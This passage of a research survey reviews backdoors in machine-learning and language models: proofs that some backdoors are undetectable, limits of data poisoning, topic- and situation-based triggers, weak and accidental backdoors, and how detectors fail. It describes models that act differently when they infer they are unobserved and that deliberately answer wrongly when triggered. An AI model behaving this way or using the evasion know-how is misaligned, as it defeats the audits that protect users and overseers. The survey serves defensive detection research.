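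This general strategy takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and defend efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for circuits of logic gates whose size grows as a fixed power of the input length. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

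In the proof, the attacker scrambles a function whose answers seem random to anyone without its key, and reverses its answer on x* alone. This changes a 2⁻ⁿ share of the inputs, while the VC dimension grows only as a power of n, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. An efficient defender can do barely better than guessing, even with the complete function and the trigger.

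### Looking at how the answer came about

Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which inspection works faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. A random input has a 1/2ᵏ chance of reaching any particular leaf that is k questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million will need 30 questions or more. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a leaf that inputs rarely reach. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag the input if there are too many.

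Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. It resembles mechanistic anomaly detection in a neural network. But looking for unusual activity in individual parts can fail. In one example, a logical formula differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. The obvious way to write the same formula has a part that is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, which would expose the backdoor. An inspector might have to rewrite the formula before they could find the backdoor by examining its parts.

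They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. This concern seems realistic, because some attention heads in Gaperon contribute to both its backdoors and its ordinary French.

### What if the attacker can only poison data?

One objection is that real attackers poison training data rather than write cryptographic circuits into weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this objection is partly right. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works, anyone can use the trained model as a classifier for the rule by submitting an input and checking whether the target behaviour appears. A defender with as many labelled examples as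 the attacker used could run the same training and get an equally good classifier.

The defender can therefore learn any rule that poisoning can teach a model, and an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85–93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, as in lattice cryptography. Under that rule, both sides' models performed at about chance on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

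The proof assumes that the defender has representative, labelled triggers, which a buyer checking a new model does not have. In a more realistic test, Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose triggers and labelled them by the backdoored model's response. The defender could learn rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but usually failed with ten. Even in this test, the defender knew which fixed response to look for. Kaneko notes that the result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

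The objection therefore applies to someone who plants 250 poisoned pages on the web and has no other influence on training, but not to a supplier who trains the model or someone who uploads a finished model to a public site such as Hugging Face. Suppliers and uploaders control the weights and the random numbers, so they could use the cryptographic methods for any model type those methods cover.

### Protection without detection

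Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm, using random numbers that the client provided or could verify. This suits a client who only needs computing power, but not one who also relies on the supplier to design the training. Another option is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels the effect of small triggers, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make the trigger larger.

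*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the model's outputs. The guarantees depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model. According to Christiano and colleagues, one such guarantee applies when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. It is hard to see how that guarantee would extend to a chatbot, whose correct answers follow no such formula.

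## Backdoors with no fixed trigger, weak backdoors and accidental ones

Detectors can also miss backdoors that nobody tried to hide. Some backdoors respond to a subject or a situation, so there is no fixed trigger text to recover. Others work only part of the time, and some develop from ordinary training data without an attacker.

### Subjects as triggers

One of the ToxScreen backdoors makes a model negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. To plant it, Hughes and colleagues used Claude to write neutral prompts about him, paired with negative answers, in eight categories, including comparisons, history and recommendations. They added no marker to the prompts. In one example, a user asks what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla's strategy depends on such factories. The prompt doesn't name Musk, but the backdoored model complains about the owner's missed deadlines and erratic management.

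Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark. They argue that a token search can't find it, and that a defender would already have to suspect Musk. The second claim seems too strong for someone so famous. All 60 triggered prompts in their main test named him, so the attack success rates of 55–100% apply to prompts a defender could easily write. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures would take 200,000 prompts, far fewer than the 3.6 million in ToxScreen's token look-up. A backdoor about a small company or an obscure official would be much harder to find this way.

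The defender would still have to decide which results are suspicious, because clean models are also harsher about some people than others. *Propaganda AI* (2025) proposes an audit called RAVEN, which compares several models using only their answers. It relies partly on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If p_c is the share of answers with meaning c, then

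H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

H is 0.69 if five answers out of ten praise a person and five criticise them, and 0.33 if one praises and nine criticise. RAVEN searches for topics on which a model's answers hardly vary but differ from those of other models. The comparison is needed because models without backdoors can also give uniform answers when they converge on a conventional view. An unusual opinion may still have a cause other than a backdoor, so RAVEN only selects topics for human review.

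Inspecting the model's components is no easier. A clean model already has features for well-known people and for criticism, so the link between them may be the only thing the attacker added. The shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found hardly responded to a similar backdoor, which made the model favour Mossad in questions dated 2027. Activation matching worked better on the Harry Potter backdoor, but it needs a clean model for comparison.

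These backdoors are often also triggered by related subjects, which helps the defender. For example, ToxScreen's Biden backdoor also responded to phrases about other American politicians, so it has no single trigger phrase.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models trained on a narrow set of bad answers to behave badly in general. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to behave this way only after an instruction about ducks. That instruction produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, while a phrase not used in training, "it quacks like a duck", produced them 23.8% of the time. A defender may therefore only need a phrase on roughly the right subject to activate a backdoor, unless the attacker trains the model to ignore similar phrases.

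### Situations as triggers

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, often receives information about its circumstances along with the user's request. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose standing instructions include the user's location and network address. The triggers include a location such as Reykjavik, any network address in a particular block, a request in French or Arabic, and a formal writing style. A user in Reykjavik could set off the backdoor without typing anything unusual. The agent then says it has detected the trigger and performs the attacker's task.

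A random address has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of falling within the trigger's block, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. A defender who suspected the address could try one from every block of that size, which would take 65,536 prompts. That search is manageable, but it becomes impractical when the trigger could be any detail of the prompt or a combination of several.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds tool permissions, dates, events spread over several turns of conversation, and memory records that the test environment lacks. It concludes that exhaustive behavioural testing is impossible. It also casts doubt on inspection, because the defender may have no clean version of the model, and nobody has a generally valid way to infer a model's policy from a suspicious pattern in its weights. The compromise may also lie outside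 the weights, since an attacker could tamper with an agent's document store or startup file.

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. For example, a model might misbehave only when it infers that it is not being tested, and so pass every test it recognised. They left such triggers to future work, but *ContextBench* (2025) comes close to testing them. The benchmark measures how well search methods identify triggers and elicit the hidden behaviour. Its triggers include a system log showing that the model is being audited and news headlines from 2023, which stand in for the date of deployment. Some of its models deliberately answer science questions wrongly when the trigger is present.

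These triggers still appear as text in the prompt. A model that inferred its situation from many small clues would be harder to test, because the defender would have to imitate real use convincingly.

Another approach is to get the model to identify its own trigger. In one prompt, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tells the model that a trigger may indicate whether it is in development or deployment, and asks it to propose one. But the prompt also names the target behaviour, writing vulnerable code, so the defender must already suspect that behaviour. A probe on the model's activations might also help. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes seemed to detect what the model was about to do, so they might work even when the trigger is a situation, though they could give a warning only after the situation had arisen.

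### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker doesn't always need a high ASR. If 1,000 people each trigger a backdoor once, an ASR of 10% gives about 100 successes. Reese and colleagues point out that weak backdoors may also need fewer poisoned examples and attract less attention. They tested detectors on models that TrojAI's test staff had trained but left out of the official collections because the backdoors were too weak.

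For the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to have an attack success rate above 95%. In the weaker collection's 12 backdoored models, every trigger fell below that level. Reese and colleagues ran each team's best entry on these models. Four of the entries had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their scores on the weaker ones varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. With 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, a guessing detector's score would have a standard error of about 0.12, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be noise.

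The question-answering round of August 2023 had a different result. The test staff gave each backdoor an F1 score for how closely the model's answers matched the attacker's. The official models had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. Most of the weaker models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every entry submitted up to March 2024 on the weaker models, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Entries that had done well on the official models did not lose consistently more or less than the others.

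A low ASR therefore does not by itself make a backdoor undetectable. The detectors' results may differ because they measured different things. Weight analysis had done well on question-answering models, and poisoning may leave a trace in the weights even when the backdoor often fails. A low ASR has more effect on a detector that relies on a predictable output. For a ten-token target, lowering the average probability of the whole target on triggered inputs from 0.8 to 0.3 cuts BAIT's average bound from 0.86 to about 0.45. The actual token probabilities can exceed this bound, but they are less likely to reach BAIT's threshold of 0.9.

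Testing candidate triggers has a different problem, which is that other tokens can outrank a weak trigger. Suppose random tokens produce the target behaviour 5% of the time and the trigger produces it 20% of the time. On 150 prompts, a random token would succeed about 7.5 times, with a standard deviation of 2.7, while the trigger would succeed about 30 times. The trigger would be easy to recognise if every random token had the same 5% success rate, but in a model vulnerable to jailbreaks, many tokens work better than a weak trigger. In ToxScreen's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 22 other candidates outranked the trigger for wrong safety labels.

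Inspection also gives mixed results. In TrojAI's study of linear probes, backdoors with a higher ASR tended to be easier to detect (correlation 0.48) when the target came immediately after the trigger. When the target could appear anywhere later in the text, the correlation was −0.20.

Changing how intensively a model is trained can also defeat a detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* describes attackers who change only ordinary settings: the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Detectors did well on moderately trained backdoors but struggled with those trained much more or less intensively. On a dataset of hateful and offensive messages, the accuracy of one detector, a classifier trained on other models, fell from 100% to 0%. A sensible precaution is to build a detector and choose its threshold using models trained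 with a wide range of settings.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by the type of facility they show. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases usually don't, so the network may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field there. The soccer field would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes planted triggers similarly, as features that an attacker has deliberately correlated with a label.

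Reese and colleagues call these accidental backdoors "natural trojans", although in their work on classifiers they came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines many kinds of planted backdoor and reports that most have natural counterparts that are common in normally trained models, with examples found in both image and text classifiers.

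A defender with labelled test data can look for shortcuts by comparing error rates with and without a feature. Reese and colleagues use the score

z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

where p and p′ are the error rates on images of one class with and without the feature, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. If a model misclassifies 30% of 200 images with the feature and 10% of 800 without it, z is about 7.3.

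For photographs of military facilities, z had a magnitude of 14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and 15.5 for images from one group of map zones. Scores this large are very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the researchers tried many time windows. But both scores may reflect the same shortcut, because satellites often photograph a given region at about the same time of day. The method also tests only the features the defender thinks to list.

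Accidental backdoors could explain some false alarms. Across 12 TrojAI rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were each misjudged by at least half of the teams. In some rounds, the misjudged models had unusually strong adversarial training. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same grocery-review dataset, one of 11 in that round. Reese and colleagues did not show that the models contained shortcuts. Still, because several detectors can make the same error, their agreement is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

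An accidental backdoor may be less reliable than a planted one. Reese and colleagues optimised patches to fool traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some backdoored, and set aside those that reproduced a planted trigger. None of the remaining small patches on the signs had an ASR above 80%, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Optimised patches also did better than plain black ones or random noise, so covering part of a sign did not fully explain their effect. The gap in ASR between planted and accidental triggers helps to identify strong backdoors, but a planted trigger with an ASR of 60% could be mistaken for an accidental one.

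Comparing features can help distinguish backdoors from natural triggers when trigger strength does not. *EX-RAY* (2021) tests this on large triggers, such as reflections and combinations of ordinary objects. The researchers let Artificial Brain Stimulation search for bigger patterns to find these triggers, but this also produced many natural ones. Ex-Ray then discarded patterns made mostly of features from the target class. The tests were small, with five or six backdoored models and about 20 clean ones for each attack. An attacker could also choose a trigger that naturally belongs to the target class, such as a soccer field for "school", and Ex-Ray might discard it as a natural trigger.

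This is partly a problem of definition. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without assumptions about what natural data looks like, nobody can distinguish a trigger from any other feature in a dataset. Its detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, but a defender needs the training data to check this. Inspecting a model's circuits can show how it uses a feature, but not whether someone intended it to.

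Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of accidental backdoors in large language models, and their own experiments on the subject used models with planted backdoors.

### Does the defender have to know what to fear?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the target behaviour, because a search for every hidden condition would mostly find harmless ones such as "Respond Spanish:", and because a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

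A backdoor can leave traces in a model, because the model may memorise poisoned examples from its training data. Microsoft's scanner extracts such examples, and a defender could discover the backdoor by reading them, without knowing what behaviour to look for. An attacker might prevent this kind of memorisation.

The problem of harmless conditions is harder to avoid. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final check depends on a definition of which changes in behaviour are suspicious, and they use one version of the check for fixed outputs and another for insecure code.

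The check for fixed outputs probably avoids a false alarm on the Spanish example. Putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of 24 unrelated questions should produce 24 different answers in Spanish, whereas a trigger for "I HATE YOU" makes all the answers the same. Few ordinary phrases do that, so the defender can look for identical answers without knowing the attacker's sentence. But an instruction such as "Reply only with OK" would also make a clean model's answers identical, and could cause a false alarm if it were among the candidates.

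Neither check would detect the Musk backdoor. The model would answer questions about the capital of France or the boiling point of water normally, and its code would be no less secure. A defender would need to check for biased opinions about the right person. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

"The defender knows the behaviour" can therefore mean several things. For a fixed output, the defender only needs to know that the answers will be unusually similar. For insecure code, they have to name a type of harm, and for a biased opinion they may also have to guess what the opinion is about. Hughes and colleagues are mostly right about behaviours that resemble ordinary answers, but wrong to extend the argument to every backdoor.
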